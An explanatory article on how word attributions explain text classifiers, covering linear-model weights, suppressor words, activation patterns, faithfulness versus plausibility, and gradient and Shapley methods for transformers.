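# Word-level attributions as explanations of text classifiers

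## Text classifiers, word weights and word attributions

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage of text one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones or flag abusive posts. The label comes without a reason, so developers often show the words that counted most towards it, either as a ranked list or by colouring the text itself. These displays look much the same for any model, but how the word scores are obtained depends on the model. In a linear bag-of-words model, every word has one fixed weight, which a developer can read directly. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind present-day language models, has no such weights, so someone has to choose a method for computing a score for each word.

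### Labels for whole texts

A task is sequence-level when the whole text, or a pair of texts, receives a single label. In sentiment classification, the usual example, the text is a review and the label is positive or negative. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a textbook chapter, illustrates this with snippets such as "awful pizza and ridiculously overpriced", where two or three words almost determine the label. In topic classification, the label is a subject, such as space flight or computer graphics, and the evidence tends to be spread across words throughout the text.

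In natural language inference, the classifier receives two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from a standard dataset in which "I'm confused" is followed by "Not all of it is very clear to me", and the label is "entails". The sentences have no word in common, and the label depends on how they relate rather than on any single word in either of them.

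### From counts to a score

A bag-of-words model is a classifier whose input records only which words occur in a text and how often. To build one, a developer splits the training texts into words, gives each distinct word a column, and turns each document into a row of counts. This discards word order. *Feature extraction*, part of the documentation for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?", which produce identical rows. Adding a column for every pair of neighbouring words restores a little of the order, since "is this" occurs only in the question. The rows are long and consist mostly of zeros, because ten thousand e-mails might use 100,000 distinct words between them, while any one e-mail uses between 100 and 1,000.

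Raw counts give too much room to words like "the". The common remedy is TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which scales a word's count up if the word is rare in the corpus. In scikit-learn's default version, a word $t$ in a document $d$ has the value

$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \left( \ln\frac{1+n}{1+\text{df}(t)} + 1 \right)$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the count of the word in the document, $n$ is the number of documents and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document keeps its plain count; a rarer word gets a multiplier above 1. The library then divides each row by its Euclidean length, so that long documents do not get large values merely for being long. In scikit-learn's worked example, a document with raw values of 3 and 1.85 ends up with 0.85 and 0.52. This last step has a side effect that matters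 for explanations: a word's value now depends partly on which other words share the document with it.

Logistic regression turns the row of values into a probability. Each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the model multiplies the word's value $x_i$ by that weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b$, the bias:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the positive class. Solving for $z$ gives $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the sum is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the class to the probability of the alternative. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log odds of 0, 0.73 to 1, and 0.95 to about 3. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels of the training texts, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

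In logistic regression on a bag of words, each word has the same weight in every document. A word's contribution is its weight times its value in a given document, so it can vary between documents. The model is additive because the log odds are the sum of these contributions, one per word.

### Five words and two reviews

Suppose a sentiment classifier has a vocabulary of five words, ignores all other words, and was trained on 999 reviews. The weights below are invented, and the example skips the division by length and rounds the multipliers to keep the arithmetic short. Review A reads "The film was not great." Review B reads "Not funny, not sad, not short: a boring film."

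| Word | Reviews with the word | Multiplier | Weight | Contribution in A | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 999 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| film | 499 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| not | 399 | 1.9 | −0.5 | −0.95 | −2.85 |
| great | 99 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.98 | 0 |
| boring | 49 | 4.0 | −0.7 | 0 | −2.80 |
| (bias) | | | | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Log odds | | | | 1.00 | −5.78 |
| Probability of "positive" | | | | 0.73 | 0.003 |

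Ranked by the size of their weights, the top words are "boring", "great" and "not". In review B the order changes: "not" occurs three times and edges past "boring", although its weight is smaller. Review A comes out positive, which is wrong. The model has no term for "not great". It has one term for "not", which takes off 0.95 wherever the word stands, and another for "great", which adds 1.98. Deleting "great" would lower the log odds by exactly that amount, to −0.98, and the label would flip. (With the division by length the sum would be less tidy, because deleting one word raises the values of the others.)

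Learned weights are harder to interpret than invented ones. For instance, a suppressor word can get a large weight even though it is unrelated to the label, because it cancels noise in another word.

Linear models of this kind are still used, mostly as baselines for larger ones. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, argue that researchers should always run one alongside a transformer, and find linear methods competitive on many text datasets. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, reports a validation score of 0.868 for logistic regression on TF-IDF values of words, word pairs and short character strings, against 0.911 for a fine-tuned transformer. Both scored far lower on text from a different source, at 0.462 and 0.496 respectively. If the linear model really is easier to explain, a developer could reasonably choose it when the scores are this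 close.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a transformer from 2019 that many text classifiers build on, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. For each token in the text, BERT first looks up an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, in a table and combines it with a code for the token's position.

Attention then mixes the positions. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, use to introduce it, the new vector at position $i$ is a weighted average of the vectors at all the positions that the model can draw on:

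$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} x_j$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1. The model computes them for each text by comparing the vector at position $i$ with each of the others, and more similar vectors get larger weights. The full version first multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, producing one vector to compare with the others, one for the others to be compared with, and one to be averaged. Jurafsky and Martin show why this mixing is useful with two sentences about a chicken that did not cross the road, one ending "because it was too tired" and the other "because it was too wide". The word "it" means the chicken in the first and the road in the second, so its vector has to differ between them. BERT computes twelve such averages in parallel, passes the result through a small network, and repeats these steps in each of its twelve layers.

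For classification, BERT places a special token in front of the text. After the last layer, the vector $h$ at that one position stands for the entire input, and a classification layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ and converts the results into probabilities:

$$y = \text{softmax}(hW)$$

The softmax function makes the outputs positive and scales them to sum to 1. Developers first train the network to fill in missing words in ordinary text, then fine-tune it together with $W$ on labelled examples.

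No part of this model corresponds to the weight of 0.6 for "great". With three labels, $W$ holds 768 × 3 = 2,304 numbers, but they are weights on the coordinates of $h$, not on words. The embedding of "great" is a fixed list of 768 numbers, none of them tied to a label, and from the first layer onwards the vector at that position depends on the neighbouring words. Each position also has 144 sets of attention weights, twelve in each of twelve layers, but these describe how the model mixes vectors and do not show whether a word counts for or against a label.

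So a score for "great" in a transformer always has to be calculated separately. A word attribution is a number stating how much a word in one text counted towards the model's output. Some attribution methods delete words and record how the output changes, while others use the model's gradients. One popular method, LIME, deletes words at random and fits a small linear model, called a surrogate, to the changes in the output. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) proved that for a linear classifier, LIME's score for a word is close to the word's coefficient times its TF-IDF value, which is the contribution in the table above. A transformer has no such contributions to check the scores against.

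### Three meanings of "top words"

A list of top words can describe a model, one decision, or a kind of writing. People easily confuse these uses because the lists may be identical.

A global explanation describes the model across all inputs. For example, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* trains a linear classifier on 2,034 posts from four internet discussion groups and ranks the words for each group by weight times average TF-IDF value. The ranking method affects the list, because ranking by weight alone would include words that rarely occur. The top five words for the atheism group were "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech".

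A local explanation covers one text. It is usually a highlight, with one colour for words that counted towards the label and another for words that counted against it. The highlight can rank words differently from the global list. In Review B, "not" ranks first in the highlight but third by weight.

The remaining reading is that members of the class, such as atheists or dissatisfied customers, characteristically write this way. The word "caltech" shows how this reading can be wrong. The developers traced it to the e-mail addresses in the posts, including that of a participant called Keith at the California Institute of Technology, whose messages other people had quoted. The classifier did rely on the word, so the global list was accurate, but it was worthless as a description of how atheists write. When the developers stripped out headers, signatures and quotations, "keith" and "caltech"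 both dropped out of the top five, and the test scores, which the leaked names had inflated, fell.

Researchers still draw conclusions about language from such lists. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting disinformation about the life sciences, examines the 100 most important features of a linear classifier and notes that colloquial terms such as "re" and "your" were associated with disinformation. This may well be true of disinformation in general, but the weights would look the same if the disinformation in this dataset merely came from websites that write more informally. Distinguishing between these explanations would require texts from other sources.

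A word can be a reliable predictor of a class and still mislead readers about why. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon reviews, with 200,000 reviews for each of five product categories, and selected the 200 words with the highest coefficients and the 200 with the lowest. "Problems" predicted positive reviews and "fit" predicted negative ones. The classifiers did well on new reviews, so neither association was a fluke of training. Buyers of car parts mention fit when a part doesn't fit, and take it for granted when it does. A reader who sees only the word "fit" highlighted as negative is likely to distrust the model or guess the wrong reason.

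### Faithfulness and plausibility

The problems with "caltech" and "fit" both come from a gap between what a model computes and what a person finds sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defined the two sides of this gap as faithfulness and plausibility, and most later work uses its definitions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

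In Review A, "The film was not great", the plausible attribution differs from the accurate one. Many people would probably pick "not" as the word that matters most, so a highlight that credited "not" with the label would be plausible. It would be false of the five-word model, in which "not" counted against the label "positive" and "great" produced it. A highlight on "great" seems to miss the point of the review, but it is accurate, and it shows a developer what went wrong, which a highlight on "not" would have hidden.

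Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite failure in systems that train a separate text generator on explanations written by people. The output sounds plausible because it imitates those explanations, but nothing ensures that it reflects the classifier's computation. They think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind when the stakes are high. For example, a judge might read an explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the program's actual grounds.

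Nobody can therefore establish that a highlight is faithful by finding it reasonable. Anyone who could tell by inspection whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the highlight. The evidence has to come from the model, for example from removing the highlighted words and measuring how much the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out.

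In a linear model the contributions add up exactly to the log odds, so this worry can seem unnecessary. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* accordingly calls bag-of-words methods transparent and easier to explain to users. Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept that based on the design alone, because they think a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. They give the example of attention weights, which some researchers had accepted as explanations by construction until later experiments cast doubt on them.

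## What the weights of a linear classifier do and do not say

In a linear classifier, a word's weight is the amount by which the log odds change when the word's value rises by one and every other value stays the same. Averaging the word's contributions, $w_i x_i(d)$, over a corpus of $n$ documents gives another quantity, the average contribution:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d} w_i\, x_i(d) = w_i\,\bar{x}_i$$

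Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the word's average value, counting documents that lack the word as zero. Developers rank words by any of these and tend to call the result "top words" whichever they use.

### One model, three lists

Each definition gives a different list for the five-word sentiment classifier described earlier. Suppose "the" occurs five times in the average training review, and each other word occurs exactly once in the reviews that contain it.

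| Word | Weight | Contribution in Review A | Average value | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| not | −0.5 | −0.95 | 0.76 | −0.38 |
| great | 0.6 | 1.98 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| boring | −0.7 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

Ignoring the signs, the three words with the largest weights are "boring", "great" and "not". The words that contribute most to the score of Review A ("The film was not great") are "great", "not" and "film", and those with the largest average contribution across the corpus are "the", "not" and "great". "Boring" has the largest weight but ranks fourth by average contribution because only one review in twenty contains it. "The" ranks first because it is so common. It adds about half a point to the score of a typical review, whether positive or negative, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two, and a larger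 bias would have the same effect.

Each contribution in the list also depends on an unstated comparison. The 0.10 for "the" comes from comparing Review A with the same review without that word. A developer could instead compare Review A with the average review, using $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. "The" occurs once in Review A but five times in the average review, so its score becomes −0.40 and it counts against the label "positive". "Boring" gets +0.14 because it is absent from Review A. Both methods add up to the same log odds once the constant is adjusted, so the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

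### Lists that change while predictions barely move

The size of a weight depends on the units of the word's value. Suppose "refund" occurs in 9 of the 999 training reviews and "bad" in 199, so their TF-IDF multipliers are 5.6 and 2.6. If the weights are −0.4 for "refund" and −0.7 for "bad", "bad" ranks higher. Rewriting the same model to use plain counts means multiplying each weight by its word's multiplier, which gives −2.24 for "refund" and −1.82 for "bad". This reverses the ranking without changing any prediction. The words' contributions also stay the same, since one occurrence of "refund" lowers the log odds by 2.24 in either version.

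If the developer retrains the model instead of rewriting it, the units also affect the fit. The usual penalty depends on the size of the weights, and a word with a large multiplier needs only a small weight to have a given effect. TF-IDF gives rare words larger multipliers, so the model incurs a smaller penalty for using them.

Rare words are also the ones whose weights depend most on the strength of the penalty. Take a word that occurs in only five training reviews, all of them positive, and a common word that occurs in 400, of which 300 are positive. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each word have the value 1 where it occurs, and let nothing else in those reviews affect the log odds. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ on each weight, training settles where

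$$\frac{5}{1+e^{w}} = \lambda w \quad \text{(rare word)}, \qquad 300 - \frac{400}{1+e^{-w}} = \lambda w \quad \text{(common word)}$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight of the rare word | Weight of the common word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 2.82 | 1.10 |
| 0 | no finite value | 1.10 |

The common word ranks first with the stronger penalty, but the rare word ranks first by a wide margin with the weaker one. The choice of penalty hardly affects the predictions. Five reviews contain the rare word, and the model labels all five positive either way. Without a penalty, the rare word's weight grows for as long as training continues, because a larger weight always fits those five reviews slightly better.

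Words that occur together cause a different kind of instability. If "customer" and "service" always appear together and equally often, the log odds depend only on the sum of their weights. If the sum is −1.2, weights of 0 and −1.2, −0.6 and −0.6, or +1.0 and −2.2 all give identical predictions. A penalty on squared weights favours the even split, because the penalty is then 0.72 (leaving out the factor $\frac{\lambda}{2}$), compared with 1.44 when one word has the whole sum. A penalty on absolute values is 1.2 in both cases, so the details of the training algorithm may determine which word appears on the list. If "slow" has a weight of −0.8, it ranks behind "service" when "service" has the whole sum, but ahead of both words when they share it equally.

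Real synonyms rarely match this closely. Reviewers who write "superb" tend to write "excellent" as well, and the more often the two words occur together, the less the data determine how to divide the weight between them. When writers use one word instead of the other, each keeps its full weight, but the two split the average contribution. If 4% of reviews contain "superb" and another 4% contain "excellent", each with a value of 1 and a weight of 1.0, each word contributes 0.04 on average. Both rank below "good", which has a weight of 0.3 but occurs in 20% of reviews and so contributes 0.06, although the two synonyms together contribute 0.08.

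Lists of a classifier's most predictive words can vary even when the training sets largely overlap. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained logistic regression ten times on 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of Chicago hotels, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and recorded the 25 most predictive words for each class. Although any two training sets shared eight ninths of their reviews, only 16 words for genuine reviews and 14 for fake ones made the list every time. The classifiers performed well, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.88.

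### Suppressor words

Keeping only the words that get large weights in every training run removes words whose weights were large by chance in one sample. Suppressor words can remain, because they can get large weights every time even though they have no relation to the label.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described the problem for brain recordings. Neuroscientists train linear classifiers to distinguish two mental states from many measurement channels, and often assume that channels with large weights lie where the brain activity differs. Suppose one channel records the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance:

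$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A linear model computes

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 s + (w_1 + w_2)\,d$$

The disturbance cancels only if $w_2 = -w_1$, so the best weights are +1 and −1. They are equal in size, even though $x_2$ alone gives no information about $s$ and is useful only for removing the disturbance from $x_1$. If the second channel picks up the disturbance at half strength, so that $x_2 = 0.5d$, its weight has to be −2, and the uninformative channel then has the larger weight in absolute value.

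The sign of a weight does not show how a feature relates to the label either. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ only in the first channel, whose correlation with the label is 0.83. The second channel's correlation is 0.04, which is sampling noise. But the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so the optimal classifier gives the second channel a positive weight twice as large as the first channel's. Using both channels raises the correlation with the label to 0.92.

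The same thing can happen with words. Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on reviews from two websites, and half the reviews on each are positive. Satisfied customers write "great" once, and dissatisfied ones never do. One website also adds the line "Posted by a great member" to every review. The count of "great" then depends on sentiment plus the added line, while the count of "member" depends only on the added line.

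| Review | "great" | "member" | "great" minus "member" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Website A, positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Website B, negative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Website B, positive | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A classifier that used only "great" could not tell a positive review on A from a negative one on B and would get three quarters of reviews right on average. With a weight of +4 for "great", −4 for "member" and a bias of −2, the log odds are +2 for every positive review and −2 for every negative one. Exactly half the reviews that contain "member" are positive, but because the word now has the most negative weight, a reader might wrongly conclude that dissatisfied customers complain about their membership.

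It is harder to establish how often this happens in real data and how high the suppressors rank. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 64 channels arranged in a square, with the signal in the two left-hand corners and a disturbance in the two upper ones. Logistic regression consistently put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained no signal. Across all channels, the weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal map. Penalizing the absolute values of the weights raised the correlation to 0.65, and penalizing their squares raised it to 0.76, but the false weights in the upper right corner remained. Even a penalty that sets most weights to zero may not remove the suppressor, because good predictions may depend on it.

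This test was demanding because the disturbance made up 60% of each recording and the signal only 10%. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that such examples cover only weak signals. They took real recordings from 38 electrodes in a resting patient's brain and added an artificial signal, varying its strength and the number of electrodes that received it. Electrodes without the signal rarely ranked among the top ten, and the false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. They concluded that researchers can sometimes trust the weights, but that it is not easy to tell when.

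None of this work used text. Words such as "awful" are strong signals on their own, so the first few words on a sentiment classifier's list of top-weighted words are probably safer to interpret than the fiftieth. Suppressors can arise more easily in topic classification, where the evidence is spread over many weaker words that also vary with source, author and length.

### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed a way to convert weights into something closer to what neuroscientists were looking for. A classifier computes a score from the data. The conversion goes in the opposite direction and measures how much of that score is present in each channel, by fitting each channel's value as a multiple of the score plus leftover noise. The least-squares solution is

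$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, z)}{\text{Var}(z)}$$

where $z$ is the model's score, here the log odds. The list of all the $a_j$ is the activation pattern. It requires the training data as well as the weights, because the covariances come from the data.

For the two websites, $z$ is +2 in positive reviews and −2 in negative ones, so its variance is 4. The count of "great" has a covariance of 1 with $z$, which gives $a = 0.25$. This means that as the log odds rise by 4, from negative to positive, the average count rises by one, which is the difference that sentiment makes. "Member" has a covariance of zero with $z$, so its entry in the pattern is zero. In the simulation with 64 channels, the activation patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 with the true signal map.

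For text, converting weights to activation patterns has drawbacks. Haufe and colleagues showed that for a linear model trained by least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the true label. This covariance can be computed without training a classifier, by comparing how often a word occurs in positive and negative reviews. The proportionality is not exact for logistic regression, but the pattern still largely describes the corpus, so it can give a high score to a word that the classifier ignores. If "service" and "customer" always occur together but have weights of −1.2 and zero, they get the same entry, although deleting "customer" from a review would not change the classifier's output. The entries also depend on the units, since multiplying a word's values by ten multiplies its entry by ten.

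Many popular attribution methods have the same difficulty with suppressors as the weights. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, trained logistic regression on small artificial images modelled on the 64-channel simulation and tested whether each method ranked the informative pixels above the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME levelled off at around 0.6, even when the classifier was almost always right, while activation patterns came close to 1.

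Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the reason for a case with two features. The first contains the label plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, the second only noise with standard deviation $s_2$, and the correlation between the two noises is $c$. The optimal weights then satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

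so the suppressor has a weight of zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP, a method that averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features, all give it a nonzero score whenever $c$ is not zero. So does the test of removing a feature and measuring the loss of accuracy. Activation patterns give it zero, as do a few other methods that use the correlations in the training data.

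Activation patterns describe a linear model as a whole, but most highlights concern one text and a nonlinear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to that case with a method called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear surrogate fitted around one input, for example by LIME. It then computes the covariance between each feature and the surrogate's output over real training examples, giving more weight to those close to the input. Gjølbye and colleagues used the surrogate's output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

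They illustrate the method with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the label is positive if $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the product $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which cancels the disturbance $d$ in both factors. The slope of this product along $x_3$ is $x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3$, which is usually not zero, so LIME and gradients usually give $x_3$ a nonzero score. The covariance of $x_3$ with the surrogate's output is zero, because the contributions from $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ cancel.

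On artificial images with known answers, PatternLocal clearly beat ten other methods when the label depended on a combination of shapes. When the shapes also moved and rotated against correlated noise, it did no better than simple edge-detection filters. Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal only on images. It may work less well on text because it needs many training examples that are near the input and line up with it feature by feature. Brain scans line up like this, but two reviews often have few words in common, and the fifth word in one doesn't correspond to the fifth word in the other.

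### Influence on the model and relation to the label

A simple reply to the suppressor argument is that the weight of −4 for "member" is correct. Adding the word to a review lowers the log odds by 4, and deleting it from a negative review on website B changes the label to "positive". An explanation that gave "member" a score of zero would misdescribe the classifier. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, the weight is a faithful explanation, unlike the activation pattern.

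In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues, who distrust the weights, distinguish two meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and a statistical relation to the label. They accept that a suppressor influences the decision without being related to the label. But they argue that a feature should count as important only if it is also related to the label, because people assume that an "important" feature is. Their example is a disease that is equally common in both sexes but has a marker whose normal level differs between them. A good classifier subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, and a doctor who sees that sex affected the result may wrongly infer that one sex is more at risk.

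The dispute is therefore about what the person looking at the list wants to know. A developer who wants to know what would happen if website B reworded its footer needs the weights. If the footer changed to "Posted by a great reviewer", "member" would disappear, "great" would still get its extra count, and the classifier would label every negative review on B as positive. The developer could not predict this from the activation pattern, which is zero for "member". An auditor checking whether a medical classifier uses the patient's sex also needs the weights. A linguist who wants to know how dissatisfied customers write should use the pattern or, more simply, count words in the two classes.

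Wilming and colleagues say they believe that readers assume a relation to the label, which is an empirical question. A small laboratory study by Qu and colleagues offers some support. All eight participants were confused by the words highlighted in hotel reviews. They searched the reviews for reasons why those words would indicate a fake, which a list of weights does not provide, and often arrived at reasons that had no basis in the model.

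### Predictive words that puzzle readers

Readers also need that kind of explanation for words that are not suppressors, such as "problems", which predicted positive reviews in the Amazon classifiers of Qu and colleagues. "Problems" may have looked positive partly because they removed stop words, very common words such as "the", before training. Standard stop-word lists include "no" and "not", so "no problems" probably reached the classifier as "problems". Keeping "no" would have helped only a little, since the model would have scored the two words separately, as with "not great".

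The same word can have weights of opposite sign in models trained on different corpora. "Minutes" predicted positive reviews of car products, where buyers report that a part "installs in minutes", and negative reviews of pet products, where they complain that a toy lasted only minutes. Both weights are accurate, but a reader who doesn't know the product category cannot guess the sign.

Qu and colleagues wanted to find such words automatically and then test ways of explaining them. They used a language model to estimate whether a word sounds positive or negative in a review, and looked for words for which the estimate was inconclusive or disagreed with the classifier. For 600 words, each rated by five people, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ratings. The researchers also kept only words that were useful to the classifier, meaning that leaving the word out made it measurably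 worse.

They then divided 300 people equally into six groups and showed each person four of these words. One group had no help. A second saw 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word, a third saw typical phrases such as "without any problems" and "problems with", and a fourth saw a pie chart showing what shares of the reviews containing the word were positive and negative. The last two groups saw the chart together with either the reviews or the phrases. Participants had to say which sentiment the word predicted, describe situations in which people would use it that way, and decide whether the system should treat it as strong evidence.

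Without help, they chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, the same as guessing. They chose correctly and also accepted the word as evidence only 25% of the time. The table shows which groups did significantly better than that.

| Help provided | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and accepted as evidence | Valid situations described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Phrases | yes | no | yes |
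| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Reviews and pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Phrases and pie chart | yes | yes | yes |

The pie chart helped people agree with the classifier without helping them see why it was right. People who had only the chart did not find the system more understandable or trustworthy than people who had no help did. The groups with two kinds of help did, but no group became more confident in its answers. Since the chart shows only label counts, its success also suggests that most of these words occur more often in one class than in the other, unlike "member" in the two-website example.

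Some participants worked out subtle reasons. One suggested that the singular "star" is less likely to be positive than the plural in "five stars", and another that people are rarely pleased when a product merely works. But the study has a limitation for anyone who wants to use highlights to catch a model's mistakes. All the words were truly predictive, so participants were always right to say that the system should rely on them. Phrases or charts that simply made people more willing to accept any word would have scored well, so the study can't show whether they would have led people to reject a word like "caltech" in the newsgroup classifier.

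### Why "Chicago" predicts fake reviews

Neighbouring words explain the weight of "problems", but they don't explain that of "Chicago", one of the words that predicted fake reviews in the hotel data, since nothing in "a Chicago hotel" sounds fake. In the 2025 study, Qu and colleagues therefore gave four language models the 30 words that had appeared on the lists in all ten training runs and asked what writing habits might explain them. They combined the answers into nine conjectures, which they then tested. For example, they conjectured that genuine reviews mention prices and concrete room features, while fake ones, which paid crowd workers had written for the dataset, repeat the names of the hotel and the city.

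Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so the tests matter more than the conjectures. Qu and colleagues first had each of the four models classify the hotel reviews with and without the conjectures in its instructions. Without them, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%, and the conjectures raised it by 2 to 4.5 percentage points in every model. The gain is modest, and logistic regression on word counts remained far better than any of the language models. Comparing conjectures from different sources is more informative. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right 67% of the time without conjectures and 70% with those based on the word list. Its accuracy fell to 63% with conjectures it had made from 60 sample reviews and to 60% with those from its general knowledge, which suggests that the word list led to better conjectures.

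In another test, Qu and colleagues scored every review on how well it fitted each conjecture, then trained logistic regression on the Chicago reviews using these scores, the words, or both. On reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, accuracy was 74% with the words alone, 72% with the conjectures alone, and 78% with both. The conjectures alone caught 86% of the fakes, against 60% for the words alone, but raised more false alarms. They therefore added information that was useful in new cities, but did not replace the words.

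These tests apply to the nine conjectures as a group, and the group could pass even if some of them are false. There is more specific evidence for "Chicago". When Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on the other three cities, the names of those cities were among its strongest signs of a fake. That fits the idea that the crowd workers repeated the city's name, but it explains how people wrote the reviews, not what the Chicago classifier computes. The classifier has a weight for the word "Chicago" and no term for city names in general, so that weight doesn't help it detect a fake review that keeps repeating "Houston".

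## How word attributions are computed for a transformer

A transformer has no single weight for each word, so a developer has to compute the attribution scores. Most methods either change the text and run the model again, or use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the inputs change slightly.

Every method explains a single number computed from the text. A transformer classifier computes a score for each label, the logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the number the developer has chosen to explain, usually the logit or the probability of the predicted label, and the text $x$ has $d$ words. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that all of them rely on assumptions. For example, the developer has to decide what it means for a word to be absent.

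### Leaving a word out

The simplest method is to delete a word, run the model again and record how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } i)$$

The developer deletes one word at a time and leaves all the others in place. A text of 30 words takes 31 runs, one for the full text and one for each deletion, and the developer doesn't need access to the model's internals. The score is easy to interpret because it describes the effect of an edit that anyone could make. But it can miss words that make the same point. If a review calls a film both "great" and "excellent", deleting either word may change the score little because the other remains.

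### Gradients

Gradient times input takes the 768 coordinates of a token's embedding $e_i$ in BERT, multiplies each one by the slope of the output along that coordinate and adds up the products:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{768} e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is.

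Gradient times input fails as an estimate where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the method gives the feature a score of 0.034.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

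$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.993, which is the correct change. For a word, the developer again adds up the values for all 768 coordinates. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule, because the terms inside the integrals add up to the rate at which the output changes along the line. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. The points along the line are blends of embeddings and do not correspond to real words.

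The scores also depend on the baseline, which represents a text without content. Sarpong and Commey show this with $f = x_1 x_2$ when both features equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs between the baseline and the input. Each result is correct for the baseline that the developer chose.

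### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a text, imagine starting with no words and adding them in random order. A word's Shapley value is the change in the output when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of words that does not include word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those words are added before word $i$. These scores also sum to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty text.

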